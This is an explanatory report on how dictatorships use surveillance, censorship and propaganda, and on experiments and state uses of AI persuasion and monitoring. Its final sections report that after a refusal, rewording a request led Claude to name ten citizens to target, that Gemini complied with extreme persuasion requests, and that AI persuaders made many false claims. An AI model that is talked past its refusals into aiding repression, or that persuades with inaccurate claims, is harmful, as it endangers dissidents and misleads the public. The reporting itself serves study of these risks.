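A year after Chinese police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The technology seems to have replaced some officers, but Chinese surveillance still relies heavily on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that China has about 16 million citizen informants (WBUR, 2024). In his book *The Sentinel State*, Pei argues that control in China owes less to facial recognition and location tracking than to the Communist Party's ability to organize people (interview in Cheung, 2024).

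East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is the usual standard for human surveillance. It employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population. China would need 8.4 million to match that share but probably has about 100,000 in its equivalent agency, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). But informants make up about 1.1% of the population in both cases, with nearly 170,000 in East Germany and 16 million in China. Chinese informants may report much less than the Stasi's did. Still, the figures count against Xu's claim that modern dictatorships seldom use large-scale in-person surveillance because it damages trust and requires a big bureaucracy that might turn on the ruler. China seems to have avoided the bureaucracy by leaving much of the spying to volunteers.

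*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how local governments in China divide each community into small grids and assign each grid a supervisor, a police officer and assistants, who report on residents through a phone app. By the end of 2016, 93% of communities had adopted the system. One Beijing district recruited hundreds of delivery couriers as grid volunteers. Censorship also required people, and in 2019 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had more than 3,000 censors in the city of Jinan alone.

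All these people bring back the information problem that surveillance was supposed to solve. According to Deng and colleagues, grassroots officials may exaggerate or invent small problems, such as a dirty restaurant, to take credit for fixing them. They may also fail to report a mass protest because it would make them look bad. A ruler with extensive surveillance can therefore still receive misleading reports from local officials.

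Surveillance also fails to detect some protests, and detects others that the authorities can't stop. In November 2017 more than 2,000 private teachers from over 20 provinces reached Beijing to petition the education ministry, although one of them said the authorities had used WeChat, China's main messaging app, to intercept many others. In late 2022, after nearly three years of pandemic controls that tracked almost everyone by phone, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the zero-COVID policy. Deng and colleagues conclude that grids can detect a local protest early but can hardly stop people, especially the urban middle class, from rallying around a shared demand.

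Other governments can buy China's surveillance technology. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning police contracts in places with recent unrest. But Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor that the buyers won't match China's level of surveillance, because they have no equivalent of the Communist Party and will struggle to recruit volunteers without its hold over ordinary people. AI may reduce the need for some of these people. Language models can now flag sensitive posts, which human censors did in 2019. A neighbor who notices that someone has unfamiliar visitors will probably be harder to replace.

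### More precise killing in Syria

Someone the police identified as an opponent might go to jail in the Chinese counties, but an opponent identified during Syria's civil war might die. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied how state violence varied between parts of Syria as Bashar al-Assad's government allowed or restricted internet access. When people were online, the government could spy on their messages to identify and locate its opponents. It also detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords. When it cut access, the opposition found it harder to organize, but the government also lost information about its targets.

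Killings tended to be highly targeted where the internet was available, and more of them were indiscriminate where the government slowed it or shut it down, according to Gohdes's summary in a CPH Tech Policy Brief. The analysis drew on more than 65,000 lethal attacks on civilians by government forces between 2013 and 2015 (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020, *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression*).

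The government deliberately cut internet access during offensives, so the decision to attack an area probably came first and explains both the shutdown and the deaths. We therefore shouldn't conclude that leaving the internet on would have saved the victims of indiscriminate attacks. Surveillance also mattered less in places where the government had its own people on the ground.

Shutdowns also hide deaths, which could distort any comparison. Gohdes (2014) proposed estimating undocumented killings from the overlap between separate lists of victims. If two independent lists have 100 names each and share 50 of them, there were probably about 200 victims, of whom about 50 appear on neither list. After Iran's shutdown of November 2019, Amnesty International spent six months identifying just over 300 people whom security forces had killed, far more than the press had been able to document at the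 time. Dyer and colleagues report that some witnesses had deleted their videos for fear of arrest.

Better information in Syria was therefore associated with a different kind of killing, and both kinds are kinetic harm. This fits Frantz and colleagues' suggestion that surveillance helps the police decide whom to hurt. How badly the police hurt them depends on other factors, such as whether the government is at risk of being overthrown.

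### Xinjiang

Assad was losing territory when his forces did this. The Chinese government faced no such danger in the western region of Xinjiang, which makes Xinjiang the hardest case for the view that digital control replaces coercion. The authorities there had some of the most intrusive surveillance in the world, and they used it to help fill a network of internment camps with Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Estimates of the number held range from up to one million (The New Arab, *China using facial recognition, big data to track and detain Uighur Muslims*, 2020) to 1.8 million since early 2017 (LiCAS News, *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang’s Muslims*).

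Police in Xinjiang use a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents from many sources and flags people it rates as suspicious, according to ICIJ's *Uighur repression ‘turbocharged by technology,’ confidential documents show*. Officials then decide which of them to send for "political education." Human Rights Watch obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the program had flagged the vast majority for legal behavior. Rappler's examples include phoning relatives abroad, having no fixed address and repeatedly switching off a phone. Officials also gave reasons such as "complex social ties" and being "born after the 1980s," the South China Morning Post reports. They listed only about 10% of the detainees as held for terrorism or extremism. China's foreign ministry called the report "not worth refuting."

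The list comes from an anonymous source and covers one prefecture, so it can't show how officials chose detainees across the region. But if it is at all typical, Xinjiang doesn't fit the usual distinction between targeted and indiscriminate repression. The police knew exactly whom they were detaining, down to when each person had turned off a phone, but they mostly had no evidence that the person opposed the government. By this report's definition, the repression was therefore indiscriminate, even though a computer picked out each victim by name.

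An example shows how good data can produce this result. Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 10,000 are planning violence, and a program flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 dangerous people and 499,500 harmless ones, so more than 98% of the people on its list are harmless. Governments with different aims can use the same program. A county government that wants to avoid unrest might search the list for the few dozen people who are actually organizing something, while a government that would rather lock up fifty harmless people than miss one attacker will build camps.

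Xu's theory assumes the first kind of government. Xu allows that ideology or a legacy of ethnic conflict can motivate indiscriminate repression, but argues that even states with these motives rely on surveillance and targeted repression. The data are of little use for studying such cases. The database behind the detention results had 5,007 entries for the whole of China from 2006 to 2017, and even the lower estimate of the number of people held in the camps is about 200 times that. The best statistical evidence that surveillance leads to a small number of targeted arrests therefore leaves out almost everyone China interned in Xinjiang.

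This evidence doesn't show that surveillance caused the internment. Governments deported and interned whole peoples long before they had computers, and treating Uyghurs as a threat was a political decision. The technology probably made it easier to sort through millions of people individually and to monitor those outside the camps. A state with very good surveillance can therefore still have a use for mass coercion. It may need less coercion to keep the same level of control, but it may also seek more control.

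The state also used force in the camps to try to make people hold the beliefs it wanted. Human Rights Watch, quoted in The New Arab, called the process "coerced thought transformation," and the official term, "political education," is similar. Someone who leaves a camp praising the Communist Party may have been persuaded or only frightened, and asking them won't settle which, since they would give the same answer either way.

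## Whether censorship and propaganda produce real support

Researchers who survey ordinary citizens of dictatorships face a milder version of this problem. When pollsters ask directly, more than 90% of Chinese respondents usually say they support the government, and about 80% of Russians said they approved of Vladimir Putin in the year after the invasion of Ukraine. Some people who say this oppose the government but hide it, which is called preference falsification. Others support it sincerely but would stop if they learned what the censors keep from them, which is the clearest case of engineered consent. The rest would support it even if they knew.

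### What Chinese censors delete and what officials post

Chinese censors seem to worry more about people gathering than about people disliking the government. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before censors could reach them, then checked which had disappeared. They found 87 surges in discussion and traced each to an event. When the event was a protest, or involved someone who had organized one, the censors deleted far more than usual.

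For three such events (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou), censors removed about 80% of the posts that took a side. Whether a post attacked or supported the state made no measurable difference. On topics such as the one-child policy and rising food prices, they removed about 10%, again regardless of side. They left up a post calling one city's government shameless, greedy and immoral, but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on housing demolition. They also deleted a false, nonpolitical rumor that iodized salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds out to buy salt. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they tried to remove at all times.

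This doesn't fit very well with Guriev and Treisman's model, in which censors hide the ruler's incompetence. Chinese censors in 2011 left plenty of evidence of incompetence for anyone to read. *Now Out of Never* (1991), by Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term "preference falsification", offers a better explanation of what the censors were doing. Suppose ten people all want the government gone. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on. All ten will protest if they can see one another, but if a censor hides the first protester, the other nine will stay home without anyone's opinion of the government having changed.

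The quiet that censorship produces isn't consent, but the criticism a government tolerates may help it win some consent. King and colleagues suggest that this criticism shows leaders which officials and policies people hate, so that leaders can do something about them.

The study has a large gap because it missed posts that websites blocked automatically and posts that people were too afraid to write. It also predates a 2013 crackdown on prominent online critics, so today's censors may tolerate less.

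Chinese officials write social media posts as well as deleting them. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found that the "50-cent party", government commentators who pose as ordinary citizens, almost never argued with critics, although many scholars and journalists had believed that was how they spent their time. The study used leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China, which contained 43,757 of these posts. About 80% were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were praise or suggestions that hardly anyone would dispute. Nearly all came from government offices, and nothing in the emails suggested that anyone earned 50 cents a post.

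The posts came in bursts, often when officials feared protest. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in 2013, the district office sent out an alert at 5:30 p.m. By 8:00 it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic growth and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream." King and colleagues infer that the posts are meant to change the subject, which they could do without improving anyone's opinion of the government.

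To check whether Zhanggong was typical, they looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and messaged the owners to ask whether they had experience in "public opinion guidance," the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

King and colleagues' national estimate of 448 million fabricated posts a year is much less certain, because it assumes that officials everywhere post about as much per internet user as those in one district. Even that many posts would be a small share of what people write online. About 212 million of them would be on commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, so roughly 1 in 380 posts there would be fake. King and colleagues give 1 in 178, but they also count fabricated posts on government sites. Bursts of these posts could still matter on the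 evening of a riot, but King and colleagues say they can't measure how well the distraction works.

### Fear, inconvenience and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three ways of keeping information from people. A government can use fear, by punishing those who spread or seek it. It can use friction, by making pages slow, search results incomplete and foreign sites reachable only with special software. Or it can use flooding, by burying the information under other material, as the 50-cent party does. Fear works only if people know what is forbidden, and telling them draws attention to it. Roberts argues that China's government therefore saves fear mostly for journalists, activists and others with an audience, and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else.

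Censoring people through fear affects consent differently from making information hard to reach, because people who keep quiet out of fear still know what they really think. Those who give up on a page that won't load may never learn what was on it, and their good opinion of the government is sincere, though it depends on what was easy to find.

Censorship that relies on inconvenience stops working when people want the blocked content badly enough. After China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to bypass the block and then visited other banned sites, such as Twitter, for the first time.

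In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what happens when getting around censorship becomes easy. In 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, set aside those who already used software to bypass censorship, and gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. During the first four months, they also encouraged some students to read foreign news.

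Free access alone had almost no effect. In the working-paper version, Chen and Yang (2018) report that only 53% of these students activated the software, while 86% of students who won a free video subscription at the same time activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Newsletters about blocked news sites had little effect either. Students read more when they got a series of four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. They read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week while the payments lasted, and most of the increase persisted for the remaining 14 months. At the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid for access with their own money.

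They seem to have stayed away because they underestimated how useful the information would be. Fear probably wasn't the reason, since $2.50 is too little to make up for political danger.

Reading it changed their views. Their trust in the government was 21.3% lower than that of students without access, and they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, from SCCEI, a Stanford center that studies China's economy. They also became more pessimistic about growth and the stock market, in forecasts that Chen and Yang paid them to get right. Across all outcomes the shift was moderate, moving the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

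This is some of the best evidence that censorship produces sincere support, because the students thought less of their government after learning more about it. But the *New York Times* selects its stories too, and a year of reading it might persuade people as well as inform them. The students were also unusual, because most of them came from what Chen and Yang call the most liberal university in China.

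News spread slowly from these students to others. If a student read about a censored event, the student's roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that giving many more students free access would not have spread such knowledge through the universities, but giving every student both access and encouragement would have. If they are right, the censorship works well as long as few people are curious, but could fail quickly if many people became curious.

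Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, argues that propaganda too crude to persuade anyone still works by showing the state's strength. Citizens can't judge a ruler's competence from praise that every ruler receives, but they can infer that the state is powerful, because only a strong state can make every broadcaster and teacher repeat the same slogans. Huang found that Chinese students with more exposure to political education weren't more satisfied with the political system, but they thought the state was better at keeping order and were less willing to join in dissent. This is a correlation, so something else about those students might explain it.

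In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang found that heavy-handed messages could worsen people's opinion of the regime while making them less willing to protest. An outsider who saw no protests might wrongly conclude that the propaganda had won people over.

### Support that depends on what people know

China's social credit system, a patchwork of schemes that reward and punish people for their conduct, is popular in surveys. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found the strongest approval among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban citizens, who tended to see the system as a way to promote honest dealing. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether this approval depends on people not knowing about the system's political uses. They randomly divided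 750 students at three universities into four groups. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver, another about it punishing a critic of the government, a third about both, and the last about neither.

SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports that students' average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10, and that learning about political repression under the system lowered it by 12%. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Of 646 state media reports on the system, 2.8% were negative, and only one mentioned political repression, in a single sentence. Reading about a drunk driver had no effect on support, perhaps because it told the students nothing new.

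Fear can't easily explain this result. If students had been praising the system because they were afraid, a reminder that it punishes critics should have made them more careful, but they criticized it more. But support fell by only 12%, from 7.5 to about 6.6, so ignorance explained just part of it, at least as far as one short text can show.

Other surveys have found less enthusiasm. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) put Chinese students' approval of various measures between 41% and 57%, compared with 80% in an earlier survey. The wording probably matters a lot. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,600 people in which Western descriptions of the system lowered support when people heard that it monitored social behavior, but not when they heard that it monitored finances.

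Rulers can also build support for repression by lying about its purpose. Lee Kuan Yew advised charging opponents with ordinary crimes, and this tactic seems to work. In a survey experiment by Pan, Xu and Xu, when the charge against a dissident was nonpolitical, people thought the dissident less moral, were less willing to act on the dissident's behalf, and were more supportive of the punishment. This is engineered consent to an act of targeted repression, and the people who give it may not realize that it is repression.

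In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked 2,133 Chinese internet users how much they supported four kinds of surveillance, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Everyone read about the benefits. Some also read that the state used the technology to monitor the whole population and suppress dissent, with examples from Chinese state media. In one example, officials had used pandemic health codes to stop people from withdrawing their own money from banks.

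| Type of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading about monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.3 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phones' locations | about 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Monitoring what people do on their phones | about 2.2 | −0.22 |

The last row is the most useful for judging sincerity. The midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so on average these people told a survey company that they opposed something their government does. That makes it harder to attribute their approval of street cameras to fear. But the survey took place in spring 2023, a few months after the zero-COVID controls ended, when people may have been especially tired of phone tracking. Also, roughly half the people who started the questionnaire didn't finish it, so the most cautious may be missing.

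We can sometimes learn more from what people do than from what they approve of. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider how risky it is to disobey. People who had come to believe in the rules would have no reason to stop following them when disobeying seemed less risky, so the fading suggests that surveillance made people cautious more than it won their consent.

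### Letting people answer without admitting anything

A list experiment lets people reveal a dangerous opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, three harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them, not which ones. The other group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." Suppose the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.5. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.7 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 70% of people support the president. If 90% say they do when asked directly, about 20% of the population is claiming support they don't feel.

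An answer of "two" could mean any two statements, so no individual has admitted anything. The disadvantage is that the estimate is less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 for asking 1,000 people directly. The method can also fail to protect people. Someone who agrees with all four statements reveals this by answering "four," and someone frightened enough may not trust the list at all.

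The results for China conflict. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the Communist Party exceeded 90% in direct questions but fell to between 50% and 70% in list experiments. They consider even the lower figures an upper limit, because some people may still have concealed their opposition. The list experiments also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

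Yet Chen and Yang found no hidden distrust among their Beijing students in 2015. When asked directly, 68.9% of the students did not agree that they completely trusted the central government, and the list estimate was 69.7%. The studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Admitting to less than complete trust is fairly safe, and most of the students did so openly, but saying that one doesn't support the party at all is a bigger step.

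Huang, Intawan and Nicholson (2022) used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect the government with good or bad words and is hard to fake. They found about as much trust in the government this way as when they asked people openly, and concluded that it was "largely genuine," according to Hickel in *Support for government in China*. But a lifetime of hearing the government's name next to pleasant words could produce quick positive associations even in someone who, on reflection, opposes it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that people aren't consciously lying than that their support is considered.

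*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments from early 2015, soon after the annexation of Crimea, to estimate Putin's support among Russians. The estimate was about 80%, within ten points of what people said openly. His popularity at the time seems to have been mostly real, whatever had produced it.

When Frye and colleagues repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, the lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls. Some or all of that gap may come from the method rather than from fear caused by the arrests of those years. In placebo tests, which used statements that people had no reason to lie about, the lists also produced estimates that were too low. People apparently count less carefully when a list is longer. If this lowers the average answer by 0.1, a leader with 80% support will appear to have 70%, even if nobody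 is lying. In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), they couldn't rule out that he was about as popular as the polls suggested.

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?*, used the method to measure support for the war in Ukraine soon after the invasion. In an online sample of 3,000 Russians, 71% supported the war when asked directly, compared with an estimated 61% in the list experiment. Fear, careless counting or both could explain the ten-point gap. Either way, a majority of that sample appears to have supported the war.

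### How far consent can be told apart from fear

The same counting problem could affect the Chinese results. Taken at face value, Carter, Carter and Schick's figures mean that 20 to 40 of every 100 Chinese citizens claim to support the party but don't. If the longer list lowered their estimates of support by ten points, the number would be 10 to 30. Hidden opposition is probably substantial in China, but these experiments can't show whether it is one person in ten or four in ten. In both countries, the estimates still imply that at least half the population supports the ruler when people can conceal their individual answers.

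Sincere support isn't necessarily engineered, though. A list experiment can't distinguish people whom censors have kept ignorant from people who know the government's record and like it. To tell them apart, researchers have to give people the missing information and see whether they change their minds. Chen and Yang ran both kinds of test on the same group of students. The students' concealed answers matched their open ones, and their trust then fell when they read uncensored news, so some of their support was both sincere and a product of censorship. Nobody has run both tests on a national sample, so the engineered share of majority support in China or Russia is unknown.

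Co-optation is even harder to detect. A pensioner who supports the government because it pays the pension will give the same answer whether or not the answer is secret, and reading the *New York Times* won't change it. Researchers would have to see whether support fell when the payments stopped.

Some people's support is also hard to classify as either real or feigned. When it is dangerous to think badly of the government, believing in it is more comfortable than pretending every day, so a person who starts out pretending may come to believe. Treisman describes something close to this in Russians who want to think they live in a decent country. Surveys count such people as sincere, which they are, but they may stop believing once the danger passes.

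## What AI persuasion has achieved in experiments and in state use

In experiments, talking about politics with a chatbot for about ten minutes shifts people's opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and most of the shift fades within months. Governments already use chatbots to write propaganda, but most of the content that AI companies have traced online reached very few real people. Governments seem to have gained more from using AI to watch and harass their critics.

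### How chatbots change opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that nobody tried to persuade. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

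GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's best models, was 52% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. A month after people had talked with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
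| Picking the most promising of 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to recognize which replies change minds, then used it to choose among a chatbot's draft replies. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government therefore doesn't need one of the best models, or an AI company's permission, to run persuasive chatbots.

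The small gain from personal information is surprising, given how much people worry about propaganda tailored to each reader. But the models were given only a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions a few facts such as age and political party. The experiment didn't test Amodei's prediction that AI could brainwash many people, which was about systems with years of information about each person.

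The models persuaded mainly by filling their replies with checkable claims, about 81% of which were accurate. What made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

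Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

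Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so a warning isn't much protection. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful."

### AI against expert human persuaders

By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text conversations than people who argue professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people, without telling participants whether they were talking to a human.

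| Persuader | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in a public persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the debater and public groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

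The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the AI can change someone's mind with a few perfectly chosen words. Its advantage might also shrink where people won't read long messages.

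Listeners were about as likely to think a persuader had "lied or made things up" when a large share of the persuader's claims were false as when a small share were. A government that used AI to defend a bad record could therefore get away with many false claims if nobody else corrected them.

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

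These results don't show how quickly AI persuasion is improving, because the 2025 and 2026 experiments used different issues and control groups. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing the opinions of other models, but this may tell us little about how well they would persuade voters.

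### From opinions to actions

A ruler may care more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, or about 20 more people in every 100.

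Of the eight strategies the AI used, giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the worst at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. AI may therefore be more useful to a ruling party for turning out its supporters than for winning over its opponents. Turning out supporters could be enough in an election, but a ruler who fears an uprising needs opponents to stay at home. These experiments didn't test whether AI could talk people out of acting.

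The effect on behavior may not last, either. In the expert study, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Doubts about the evidence, and models that refuse

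Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence on AI persuasion "weakly plausible." The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. The review was about AI escaping its developers' control and covered systems available up to mid-2025. It assessed only two studies of persuasion, a trial of GPT-4 in debates and a test of whether models could sabotage people's decisions. It did not assess any of the large experiments described above.

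AI can persuade people in a conversation, so the rating is out of date on that point. But the review's main concern, that results from artificial settings may not carry over to ordinary life, also applies to the newer experiments. Their participants were paid to have a political conversation that most would never have started.

Some models refuse to attempt persuasion on the most harmful subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026), a test by the research organization FAR.AI, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on topics such as radicalization. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, even though the testers used no trick to get around its safeguards.

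Refusals like these would do little to hinder a dictator, who can use propaganda that isn't extreme, such as praise for the government's new roads. In the large experiments, commercial models argued for whatever political position the researchers assigned.

### What governments have produced, and who saw it

The experiments guaranteed that someone would read the AI's messages. Real propagandists have to find an audience, and many have failed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited reports on what the user called "cyber special operations." One report claimed 300 operators in a single province. Another said that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments. The operators also ran a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's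 prime minister. OpenAI found a YouTube channel that had posted one of the campaign's videos three times, and no version had more than four views.

AI companies often grade such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. The table gives grades from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

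| Operation | What AI helped produce | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked campaigns against US data centers and tariffs | Comments, images and cartoons | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Posts for about 300 fake accounts, testimony for a UN council | 3 |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Manuals, personas, posts in six languages | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio and Telegram content | 4 |

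The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it, so even the Russian operation's grade doesn't show that any listener changed their mind.

AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, but more articles don't necessarily bring more readers. A French advertising agency with no clear ideology used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says most of the articles it identified drew little response. OpenAI found that posts from the same AI-written batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, probably depending mostly on how popular the account was.

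The content reached its largest real audiences when state media distributed it. The Russian operation used a local radio station that the Wagner Group had founded in 2017, and Russian state outlets such as Sputnik and RT also published or broadcast text that Claude had helped write. In these cases AI helped produce material for an audience that the state already had.

That makes the failures abroad a poor guide to what a dictator could do at home. A ruler who controls television and the main websites doesn't have to get past a platform's moderators. The companies also see only what people do with their own products. In their reports, the Chinese operators described mainly using models they ran themselves, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which OpenAI can't monitor.

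Some operations try to create the appearance of support. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake accounts and a setting for the number of fake views each target should get. Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the prime minister's account, but found no evidence that the company had won the government contract it wanted. Fake views could make a leader look more popular than he is, although they don't persuade anyone directly. That matters to people who decide whether to speak out by guessing what everyone else thinks.

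### Using AI to watch and silence people

The Chinese operators seem to have done more damage when they harassed individuals. According to the user's reports, they spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident to keep quiet, and used false complaints to get critics' accounts restricted. Some dissidents, according to the reports, posted less or stopped. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, and the operators had reason to exaggerate their success, but it found public traces of several of these campaigns, including the obituary.

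AI greatly reduces the work of preparing targeted repression. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, a security unit used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

In one case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance," the Chinese term for suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, it wrote guidance that named ten citizens to target for "control." Some were potential petitioners, like those police stopped with the help of the Golden Shield system.

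In the most far-reaching case, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile networks, with roughly 25 million SIM cards. One component writes a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had its warrant requirement removed. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform keeps working because it runs on local models.

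The Malian platform shows that one person can now do engineering work that used to take a team, though it doesn't supply the volunteer informants that Pei thinks other countries will struggle to recruit. Anthropic doesn't say how many arrests followed in any of these countries, so the amount of extra repression is unknown.

### What a few points can and can't do

The effects measured in experiments fall well short of control over a population. They fade, and they come from hearing only one side. Someone who talks to one party's chatbot and then its rival's might end up with roughly the views they started with. The participants were also mostly giving opinions on single policies, which is very different from accepting a government they can never remove.

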